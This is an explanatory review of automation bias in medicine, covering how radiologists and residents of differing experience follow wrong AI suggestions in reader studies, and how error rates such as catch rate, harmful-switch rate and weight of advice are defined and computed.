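# How expertise affects whether reviewers follow wrong AI advice

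## What does it mean to be misled by AI advice, and how is it measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems mark possible tumours on X-ray images, propose diagnoses and rank job applicants, but a person usually makes the final decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists mandatory human oversight among the most often proposed safeguards against the harms of such systems. Oversight works only if the person notices when a suggestion is wrong, so it seems natural to give the job to someone experienced. Researchers have tested whether experience helps by showing wrong suggestions to specialists and novices, and their findings depend a good deal on what they count as being misled.

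### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over one's own judgement or other evidence, so that the system's errors become the user's errors. For example, a radiologist who has judged a scan clear shows automation bias by reporting a tumour because the software marked one. The concept originated in aviation. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of the concept in healthcare, defines it more briefly as over-reliance on automation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which the bias arises when people use the automated cue as a substitute for looking carefully themselves.

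The resulting mistakes come in two forms. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, such as reporting a lesion that the AI marked but that isn't there. An error of omission is missing something because the AI did not flag it, such as overlooking an unmarked fracture on an X-ray. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error in an experiment where participants prescribed drugs using software that raises an alert when a prescription looks dangerous. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a real problem, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. They also acted on false alerts. Omissions were somewhat more common than commissions, though the difference was statistically significant only in simple tasks with interruptions.

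The terms "commission" and "omission" describe what the software displayed, not the type of clinical harm. For example, a dermatologist who accepts an AI's wrong "benign" label for a melanoma makes an error of commission, even though the result is a missed cancer. Definitions also differ on what the person must have known. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reserves "commission" for clinicians who follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. By that definition, a beginner who accepts a wrong diagnosis because they have no reason to doubt it has not made a commission error. The broader definition, which covers any wrong suggestion acted on, makes errors easier to count, but it doesn't separate deference from ignorance, and this causes much of the difficulty in comparing novices with experts.

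The medical experiments use three statistical terms repeatedly. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test or reader correctly identifies. A radiologist who recalls 40 of 50 women with breast cancer for further tests has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test or reader correctly clears. A radiologist who clears 855 of 950 women without cancer has a specificity of 90%. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two conditions, where the odds are the number of times the event happens divided by the number of times it does not. If radiologists misread 20% of certain scans unaided (odds of 1 to 4) and 50% of them after a wrong AI mark (odds of 1 to 1), the odds ratio is 4.

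That last figure is easy to misread, since the error rate in the example grew only two and a half times. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports both percentages and odds ratios, so the two can be compared. Adding explanations to correct AI advice raised the share of cases in which participants followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. The odds rose from about 2.32 to about 2.94, an odds ratio of 1.26. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.20). Because that interval contains 1, the result is compatible with no difference.

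### How a reader study works

Most of the evidence from radiology and pathology comes from reader studies, in which several clinicians judge the same set of cases, usually with and without AI. The researchers know the right answers from a reference standard such as a biopsy. A reader's performance on the same cases without AI is the unaided baseline. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices for makers of image-reading software, treats this baseline as generally the most relevant comparison. It also notes that statistical power is greatest when every reader reads every case.

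Researchers can collect the unaided and aided judgements in two ways. In a sequential design, the clinician commits to an answer, sees the AI output, and may then revise the answer. In a cross-over design, the clinician reads the same cases in two sessions, one with AI and one without, separated by a washout period that lets the memory of the images fade. The FDA recommends a washout of at least four weeks, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, left two weeks between the sessions of a tumour-cell experiment with pathologists.

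Sequential and cross-over designs both have drawbacks. A sequential design records changes of mind directly, but it gives readers extra time on each case, and the FDA warns that they may hold back in the unaided reading, knowing that help is coming. Readers who commit to an answer first may also defend it more than they would in a clinic where the AI mark is on the screen from the start. A cross-over design is closer to that clinic, but answers can change between sessions for reasons other than the AI, because clinicians sometimes disagree with their own earlier reading of an image. Without a group that reads twice unaided, researchers can't subtract those reversals.

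Some experiments show the AI output from the start and never collect a first judgement. They can establish that error rates rise when the AI is wrong by comparing groups or sessions, but they cannot show who changed a right answer to a wrong one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives a different reason to collect the person's own prediction before the advice, because researchers can then compare the results with what the person alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two would achieve. Collecting a first judgement is well established outside medicine. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 used a procedure of two or more steps, while four (some with several sub-studies) showed the advice from the start.

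Wrong advice can come from a working model's real errors, or researchers can plant it. Rosbach and colleagues used a working model's errors, partly for realism, while the mammography studies in the next section used planted ones. Planting lets researchers control how many suggestions are wrong, in which direction, and how difficult the cases are. Real errors are more credible, but they may fall on images that are also hard for people, which lowers unaided accuracy on the cases where the advice is wrong. About a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI.

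The cases in these studies differ from those in daily practice. Researchers usually include a higher share of diseased cases, and readers who notice may change how they read, which the FDA calls context bias. Readers also know that no patient's treatment depends on their answer. The FDA advises against choosing cases by how the software performs on them. That is sound advice for estimating a product's overall benefit, but a study of wrong advice needs enough AI errors to measure their effect, so its designers often have to choose cases this way. The results then show what happens when the AI errs. To estimate how often patients will be harmed, a hospital also needs the AI's real error rate. Sánchez goes further and treats findings from simulated reading experiments only as a source of hypotheses.

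### Counting the times a reader is misled

Where the first judgement, the AI suggestion and the final judgement can each be right or wrong, eight sequences are possible.

| First judgement | AI suggestion | Final judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reader resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error |
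| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Recovery despite wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Useful correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance after first agreeing |

A harmful switch occurs when a reader makes a correct judgement unaided, then abandons it for a wrong AI suggestion. This is called a negative consultation in some of the medical literature, and it is the clearest sign that the advice did harm. Under-reliance is the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

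Measures of over-reliance differ in how they treat shared errors, where a person reaches the same wrong answer as the AI before seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis show that one tradition counts these cases as over-reliance because the person ended up with the AI's wrong answer, while a newer scheme by Schemmer and colleagues excludes them. The argument for the newer scheme is stronger. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Explain To Decide* (2023) adds that it matters ethically whether the AI led someone into an error or the person would have made it anyway. The choice of scheme affects comparisons by expertise because novices are wrong more often without help. They therefore make more shared errors, and under the older scheme they look more deferential even if the advice never changed their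 answers.

The simplest summary is the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong suggestions on which the reviewer still reaches the right answer after seeing the advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) recommends reporting it together with unaided accuracy on the same cases and the difference between the two. Unaided accuracy on all cases is not a substitute, because the cases the AI gets wrong may be unusually hard.

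Harmful switches need a denominator, and published rates use different ones. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. Unaided, the radiologist was right on 16 of those 20, and after seeing the AI's suggestions abandons 4 of the 16 correct answers. The harmful-switch rate is then

- 4 of 100, or 4%, as a share of all cases;
- 4 of 20, or 20%, as a share of the AI's errors;
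- 4 of 16, or 25%, as a share of the correct answers that the radiologist had to lose.

All three rates are correct, but they serve different purposes. A hospital manager may want the 4%, since it measures the harm across the whole workload, but it depends on the AI as much as on the reader. If a better model halved its errors to 10, and the same radiologist abandoned 2 of 8 correct answers, the rate would fall to 2% with no change in the radiologist's behaviour. The 25% would not change, so it is the figure to use when comparing people. Its complement (12 of 16, or 75%) is called relative self-reliance in the literature, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as right answers kept, divided by right answers kept plus right answers given up. Raees and Papangelis use a fourth denominator, which is every case on which the person and the AI first disagreed, including those where the AI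 was right. If the radiologist had also disagreed with 14 correct suggestions, the same four switches would give a rate of 4 in 30, or 13%.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation-bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 harmful switches out of all 560 aided judgements, including those where the AI was right. Comparing this rate with a figure of 25% computed on correct first answers would make the pathologists look far more resistant to wrong advice than the data support.

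Even the best denominator, the number of cases a person got right unaided, gives an unreliable rate when it is small, so this measure is least informative about the weakest novices. A student who was right unaided on only 2 of 20 cases and gives up one of those answers has a harmful-switch rate of 50% from a single decision. A student who was right on none has no rate, so Liu reports such ratios only where the denominator is above zero.

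### Skill and deference

The catch rate has two main ingredients, and a formula separates them. Let $b$ be the share of AI-wrong cases that the reader gets right unaided, $h$ the share of those right answers that the reader abandons, and $r$ the share of initially wrong answers that the reader puts right in spite of the bad advice. Then

$$\text{catch rate} = b(1-h) + (1-b)\,r .$$

When a task has only two possible answers, $r$ is probably small, because a reader who was already wrong sees that the AI gave the same answer and has little reason to look again. If $r$ is zero, a junior reader who is right unaided on 50% of the AI-wrong cases and abandons a fifth of those answers ends up right on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. A senior reader who is right unaided on 80% and abandons half of those answers also ends up right on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. On 20 such cases, each ends up with eight correct answers, after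 the junior abandons two and the senior abandons eight.

A study that reported only the catch rate would find no effect of expertise here, although the junior's problem is reading the images and the senior's is deferring to wrong advice. More training in image reading would help the junior but do little for the senior. The catch rate can also differ when resistance to advice does not. If the senior abandoned only a fifth of the correct answers, as the junior does, the senior's catch rate would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is 24 percentage points higher than the junior's. So a finding that specialists do better when the AI is wrong does not show that they defer less, unless the study also reports how accurate each group is without AI.

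A low $h$ is not necessarily good either, because a reader who ignores every suggestion has a harmful-switch rate of zero but gains nothing when the AI is right. Liu therefore wants studies to report performance under correct advice as well.

### Weight of advice

Many judgements are estimates on a scale, such as the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. A small shift towards a wrong suggestion is then possible without any outright switch. The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that a person moves after seeing the advice:

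$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}} .$$

If a pathologist first estimates 30% tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 70%, and the pathologist settles on 40%, the weight of advice is (40 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 across research on advice in general, and about 0.54 for general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with an AI.

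The weight of advice measures how far someone moved toward the advice, but whether they should have moved depends on the true value. The pathologist moved too little if the sample holds 70% tumour cells, but was harmed by the advice if it holds 30%. The fraction is also undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and negative when someone moves away from the advice. Some researchers clip values to the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how far people moved. Others use absolute distances, dividing the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the move. If the pathologist had gone from 30% down to 20%, away from the AI's 70%, the result would be 10 / (10 + 50), or about 0.17, which looks like a small move toward the advice.

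### Who counts as an expert

Task expertise is skill at the particular judgement under review. Few studies measure it directly, and the stand-ins vary:

- Years in the profession. Rosbach and colleagues, for instance, asked pathologists to place themselves in one of four bands, from under five years to over fifteen.
- Grade or rank, such as resident against attending physician.
- Subspecialty, for example a breast radiologist against a general radiologist reading the same mammograms.
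- Measured skill. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) divides participants into high and low ability at the experimental task itself.
- Self-rating, either of general knowledge or of confidence in a particular answer.

These measures of expertise can rank the same people differently. A general radiologist with twenty years of service may read few mammograms, while a resident fresh from a breast-imaging rotation has read hundreds in recent months. The radiologist is the expert by years and rank, but the resident may be the expert by recent practice. Years of service are also tied to other factors, such as age, when someone trained and familiarity with software, any of which could affect how a person treats AI advice. Self-ratings are common and easy to collect, but people misjudge themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* states in its subtitle that an "illusion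 of human competence" can hinder appropriate reliance on AI.

Measured skill is the closest measure of expertise, but it can mislead if researchers sort readers by their unaided score on the same cases they later use to count harmful switches. Some readers in the "skilled" group scored well only by luck. Their scores fall on the second reading, and the drop looks like deference to the AI. Researchers can avoid this by testing skill on a separate set of cases.

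Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so researchers developed most of these measures with participants who had no professional expertise.

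## Do less experienced radiologists follow wrong suggestions more often?

In experiments, the least experienced radiologists tend to follow wrong AI suggestions most often. The size of the gap is much less certain. It ranges from about 10 percentage points in one experiment to 40 in another, and some groups contain only two or three people. Part of the gap may also arise because less experienced radiologists read images less accurately, not because they defer more to the AI. Most of these experiments use mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), so their results depend on how radiologists grade what they see in those images.

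### How radiologists grade a mammogram

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS. Five categories matter here:

- Category 1 means that the radiologist found nothing abnormal.
- Category 2 is for a finding that is clearly benign, such as a simple cyst.
- Category 3 is for a finding that is probably benign. The usual response is another scan after some months.
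- Category 4 is for a suspicious finding, which usually leads to a biopsy.
- Category 5 is for a finding that looks very much like cancer, and it also leads to a biopsy.

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), calls the category crucial for deciding the next steps in care, though it is not a diagnosis. How much a one-category error matters therefore depends on which categories are confused. Confusing 1 with 2 changes little, because the patient returns to routine screening either way, but confusing 3 with 4 can leave a cancer untreated for months or lead to a needle biopsy of a harmless lump.

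Trainees often miss the exact category even without misleading advice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents (doctors training to be radiologists) with 3 to 12 months of experience in breast imaging graded 223 breasts without AI. They chose the same category as a panel of two experts in 46.6% of readings and came within one category of it in 88.6%, so about 42% of their unaided grades were wrong by one category. An AI suggestion that is one category too high or too low will therefore sometimes match an error the resident would have made anyway.

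### Twelve wrong suggestions

Much of the current debate goes back to an experiment that Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

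The researchers sorted the radiologists into three groups by experience. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives each group's average years of experience, and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's average time spent reading mammograms.

| Group | Radiologists | Years of experience | Months of reading mammograms | Correct grades when the AI was right | Correct grades when the AI was wrong |
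|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 | 5 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 | 13 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 | 129.6 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. On the 12 mammograms with a wrong suggestion, an inexperienced radiologist gave the right grade two or three times on average, and a very experienced one five or six times. The difference in catch rate is about 26 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 13 to 38 points, calculated from the group averages and the spread within each group. Chance differences between readers are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

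The middle group did hardly better than the novices, although its members had about twice as many years of experience. Only the five best readers had a decade of experience reading mammograms. But resistance to bad advice grew more steadily with experience than the overall percentages show. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far each radiologist's grades leaned toward the AI. For suggestions that were too high, the average bias score was 4.0 among the inexperienced, 2.4 among the moderately experienced and 1.2 among the very experienced. The inexperienced group's score was significantly higher than each of the other two. So a year or so of practice seems to have given radiologists some protection against false alarms, even if they still seldom chose the correct category.

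*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, cites the experiment as evidence that even the most experienced readers can be misled by wrong suggestions. That is a fair reading, since the specialists got more than half of the 12 mammograms wrong. But that result doesn't show how many of those they would have got wrong without AI.

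### The missing baseline

Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without AI, a limitation they acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging. All three groups were about 80% accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, but this can't replace an unaided baseline. A novice can reach 80% by copying the AI, so the similar scores don't show that the groups were equally good at grading mammograms.

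The published percentages therefore don't rule out that the gap in catch rates comes from skill alone. Suppose the novices would have graded 25% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, and the specialists 57%. If both groups then abandoned a fifth of their correct answers, their catch rates would be about 20% and 46%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

It does, however, sit awkwardly with the results under correct advice. Novices who were right only 25% of the time unaided would have had to accept most of the AI's good corrections to reach 80%, while rejecting most of its bad ones. That would be remarkable discernment for people with five months of practice. A more natural assumption is that a radiologist who disagrees with the AI gives way equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. Let $b$ again be unaided accuracy, and $d$ the share of disagreements in which the radiologist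 gives way. Then

$$\text{accuracy with correct advice} = b + (1-b)\,d$$

$$\text{accuracy with wrong advice} = b\,(1-d)$$

If the two sets of mammograms are equally hard, subtracting the second equation from the first leaves only $d$, so the fall in accuracy is an estimate of deference. Either equation then gives the unaided accuracy.

| Group | Fall in accuracy, as an estimate of $d$ | Implied unaided accuracy $b$ |
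|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 37% | 72% |

By this calculation, the specialists read more accurately and deferred less to the AI. The 49% for novices is close to the 46.6% that Cîrlig and colleagues measured in residents with similar experience, but the images and reference standards were different, so the match may be a coincidence.

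The estimates depend on two assumptions. They use a single number for how much each radiologist defers to advice, but specialists may well reject bad advice more often than good advice. They also assume that the 12 mammograms were no harder than the rest, which may not be true. Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity, partly because it compares each radiologist with himself or herself. That removes differences between people but not between images, because each radiologist graded different mammograms under right and wrong advice.

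The novices also had some reason to trust the AI, although they caught only 19.8% of its wrong suggestions. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own grading at 2 out of 10. The AI was right on 70% of the main set of 40 mammograms, so a novice who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. If the percentages in the first table hold for that set, the novices, who sometimes used their own judgement, graded about 62% correctly, and the specialists about 71%.

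However, an error rate of 30% is much higher than a hospital would accept from a real product, which is one reason for the caution Sánchez urges about simulated experiments. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* quotes the researchers' concern that radiologists who trust a system may stop engaging critically with its results.

### False marks on brain scans

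An experiment on brain scans included a baseline without AI, which the mammography experiment lacks. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. The scans were MR angiograms, a type of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) that shows blood vessels. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, once with AI marks and once without, at least four weeks apart.

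The study used a commercial AI and real errors it had made. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure, usually a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. The other ten contained aneurysms that it had marked correctly. The radiologists did not know about this mix. Before the radiologists started, the researchers showed them five correct marks to build trust and told them to look at the AI marks before the original images.

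Three of the radiologists were residents with no more than a year of experience in brain imaging, three were qualified general radiologists, and three were qualified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nervous system. They rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The three readers in each group rated all ten wrongly marked spots, giving 30 ratings per group. The table shows how many of those ratings were a 1.

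| Group | Confidently clear without AI | Confidently clear with the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| General radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

This is stronger evidence about deference than the mammography result, because the three groups performed almost identically without AI. The residents were as sure as the neuroradiologists that these spots were harmless, then changed their minds when they saw the marks. Poorer image reading can't explain that directly, but it could have contributed if the residents' first judgement rested on less knowledge and was therefore easier to change.

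A resident who moved from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" became more suspicious but still had the right answer, so not every shift was harmful. The residents' specificity across all the scans fell from 0.81 to 0.66, but the drop was not statistically significant. The neuroradiologists' count was 19 out of 30 on both occasions, but some of their ratings may have gone up while others went down.

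The residents' suspicion did affect the care they recommended. They recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 wrongly marked spots with AI, compared with 9 without it. They recommended an invasive examination of the arteries once with AI and once without. The neuroradiologists recommended slightly fewer follow-up MRIs with AI (6, down from 8), and the general radiologists slightly more (9, up from 7).

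Each group had only three people, but a single credulous resident could not have produced the result alone. Each resident rated ten false marks, and the number of confident ratings fell by 12, so at least two of the three must have become more suspicious. The finding is still about only two or three trainees in one hospital. Also, two senior neuroradiologists decided which marks were false, and they had the more definitive examination of the arteries for only one patient. This gave other experts some advantage, since they were being compared with the judgment of fellow experts.

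### What the novices gained

The software that misled the residents also helped them the most. They found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, while the neuroradiologists went from 94% to 97%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a similar pattern on chest X-rays. In an experiment by Susanne Gaube's group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, physicians in internal and emergency medicine improved significantly after they saw AI advice with annotations, while radiologists improved only slightly.

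Both effects come from a readiness to change one's mind. A resident who looks again wherever the AI has placed a mark will find more aneurysms, but will also worry about more harmless loops. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the marks are false. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, half of the scans contained a correctly marked aneurysm, but in practice only about 2% of people have one. They use published figures for aneurysm software of 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. At those rates, if 1,000 people were scanned, the AI would mark about 18 of the 20 people with an aneurysm and about 162 of the 980 without one. Only about one marked person in ten would have an aneurysm. (Kim and colleagues give one in nine, which is the ratio of true to false marks.) A reader who takes most marks seriously would send many healthy people for further scans.

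The neuroradiologists may also resist false AI marks less in a clinic than they did in the experiment. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI mark for legal reasons, even if they doubted that an aneurysm was there. Kim and colleagues report that some of the more experienced readers made such comments. Another radiologist said that referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of an AI mark, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. A specialist can therefore recognise a false mark and still order a follow-up scan. No patient could sue over an answer in the experiment, so it measured what the specialists believed more than what they would have done in a clinic.

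Kim and colleagues tested only false marks, not whether readers overlook aneurysms that the AI fails to mark. Many of the radiologists said they trusted the software not to miss any.

### Obvious errors and subtle ones

How much experience helps may depend on how wrong the advice is. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested large errors. They compared ten early-stage residents with ten advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation. The residents read 15 invented cases that ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points.

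For each case, half of the residents saw the right estimate and the other half saw the wrong one. Right and wrong advice therefore covered the same cases, which solves a problem in the mammography experiment. The residents chose a BI-RADS category for each case and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents did so almost as often with a wrong estimate (89.3%) as with a right one (90.7%). The contrast was greatest when a case described a cancer and the AI called the risk low or moderate. Early-stage residents then made the right recommendation in 12 of 25 readings, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was right. Advanced residents made it in 24 of 25 readings with the wrong estimate and 22 of 25 with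 the right one.

The residents' confidence in each AI estimate, which they rated from 1 to 5, helps explain the difference. The advanced residents gave right estimates a median rating of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, so they could tell the two apart. The early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. They found the wrong estimates less convincing, but not by enough to reject them.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that the odds of agreeing with the AI when it was wrong were about a tenth as high for advanced residents as for early-stage residents (odds ratio 0.09). This exaggerates the difference in how much they deferred to the AI, because the count of automation bias includes any error a resident shared with the AI, even one the resident would have made alone. Early-stage residents certainly made errors of their own, since even when the AI's estimate was right, they put only 44% of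 the cancers in the correct BI-RADS group. The fall in their accuracy from 77.3% with right advice to 45.3% with wrong advice is better evidence that the AI influenced them. Without an unaided reading, though, we can't tell how much of that fall came from being misled by wrong advice and how much from losing the help of right advice.

The cases were also written descriptions without images. If a description mentions a lump with the typical features of cancer and the AI puts the risk at 20%, anyone who knows those features can see the contradiction. A radiologist looking at a real mammogram first has to identify the features, and the AI's advice can influence that step too.

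At the other extreme, the AI makes an error that a competent radiologist might make. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment of this type, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers moved the AI's suggestion up or down by one category without telling the radiologists.

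For half of the altered readings, Pesapane's team showed the radiologist the suggestion first and counted how often the radiologist followed it. For the other half, the radiologist gave a grade before seeing the suggestion, and the team counted how often the radiologist changed a correct grade to match the AI. For the six radiologists combined, the rates were similar, at 36.1% (65 of 180 readings) and 33.9% (61 of 180).

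| | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion shown first | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Changed a correct grade to match the AI | 38.3% | 28.3% |

Here the most experienced radiologists did only somewhat better than the least experienced, and the evidence for any difference is thin. If the three groups contributed equally to the 180 readings, then 41.7% is 25 of 60 and 30.0% is 18 of 60. The whole contrast comes from seven readings. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference is

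$$0.117 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.417 \times 0.583}{60} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{60}} \approx 0.117 \pm 0.170,$$

or from 5 points in favour of the least experienced to 29 points in favour of the most experienced. Combining both effects gives 48 of 120 against 35 of 120, and an interval from −1 to 23 points, which still includes zero. Even these intervals are too narrow. They treat 60 readings as 60 independent pieces of evidence, when they came from two people, and one unusually trusting junior could produce the entire gap. AuntMinnieEurope likewise advises caution about the results by experience.

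On the other hand, the rates may understate how much experience helped radiologists keep their correct answers. The 33.9% is a share of all readings in which radiologists saw the suggestion after giving a first grade, not just those in which the first grade was correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that the juniors' first grades were correct in 42 of their 60 readings and the seniors' in 54. The juniors would then have abandoned 23 of 42 correct grades (55%) and the seniors 17 of 54 (31%), a gap more than twice as wide as the published one.

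Comparing the two experiments suggests that experience protects well against obviously wrong advice but less well against advice that is nearly right. This is tentative, because one experiment used text and residents while the other used images and qualified breast radiologists. It is plausible, though, because knowing what cancer looks like is enough to reject a large error, while choosing between two neighbouring categories is often hard for specialists too.

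### What heatmaps changed

In the third session of the Milan experiment, the radiologists also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the AI's output. When the AI's suggestion came first, the share of wrong suggestions they followed fell from 36.1% to 17.8%. It fell from 41.7% to 20.0% among the least experienced radiologists and from 30.0% to about 17% among the most experienced, so the gap between the two groups shrank from about 12 points to about 3.

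AuntMinnieEurope reports this as a larger benefit for juniors, which is true in absolute terms. But out of 60 readings, juniors followed 13 fewer wrong suggestions and seniors about 8 fewer, a difference of only roughly five. The proportional reductions are closer, about half for juniors and somewhat under half for seniors.

Two other features of the study cast doubt on the heatmaps' benefit. The heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had seen these mammograms twice and the AI's errors once, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or growing suspicion. The researchers also created the errors by changing the AI's suggested category after the model had produced it, which could have made the heatmaps unusually useful. If they left the heatmap unchanged, a radiologist might have seen a suggestion of category 4 next to a heatmap with little highlighted, and rightly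 distrusted the suggestion. When a model makes a genuine mistake, the heatmap reflects the same mistake and may make it look more convincing. Advice with written reasons raises a similar problem.

### Why residents change a grade

Cîrlig and colleagues, unlike the researchers in these experiments, asked their radiologists why they had changed their assessments. Four weeks after the unaided session described above, their ten residents saw the same mammograms again, together with their own first grades and the output of a commercial AI system. The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings. In 79 of those, they said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. In 70, they said they trusted the AI over their own first judgement, and in the other 67 the reason was different or unclear.

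The first reason describes looking at the image again, and the second describes deferring to the AI. Residents gave the two reasons about equally often, which suggests that a count of changed answers mixes two different behaviours. Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the resident closer to the experts' grade and 80 took the resident further away. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's suggestions. No group read the mammograms a second time without AI, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

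Residents were much more likely to change a grade they had been unsure of. They changed 27.0% of the grades they had given with a confidence of 2 out of 5, and 3.6% of those they had given with a confidence of 5. This fits the 2023 experiment, in which novices had a low opinion of their own grading. It also means the AI had the most influence on cases where residents were least able to check it.

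In another 325 readings, the residents kept their category and changed only their confidence, usually becoming more confident. They gave trust in the AI as the reason for 83.4% of these changes. Only 5.5% followed from something the AI had helped them see.

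## Does experience protect when the AI misses something?

Experience seems to help radiologists reject an AI's false marks, as in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues. There is much less evidence that it helps when the AI leaves a real abnormality unmarked. In mammography, experienced readers find far fewer cancers when the AI they are using has missed them.

A false mark points to a place in the image, so the radiologist can look there, recognise a loop in a vessel or a fold of normal tissue, and reject the mark. When the AI misses a cancer, nothing shows the radiologist where to look, and knowing what cancer looks like helps only once they have looked at the right spot. To find it, they have to search the whole image as if the AI were absent, and do so for every unmarked image, although most really are clear.

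### Ten experienced readers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and the middle half had between 7 and 25 years. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI made by Lunit. The AI marked every region that it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

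The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and put false marks on 14 healthy ones. It correctly marked 26 other cancers and left 6 healthy cases unmarked.

| AI error | Measure (median reader) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 missed cancers | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 false alarms | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

The median reader found 10 of the 14 cancers the AI missed (71%) when working alone, but only 5 or 6 (39%) when using the AI. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lacked this unaided baseline. With the AI, readers missed about 45% of the cancers they had found alone, or more if they also found some that they had overlooked without it.

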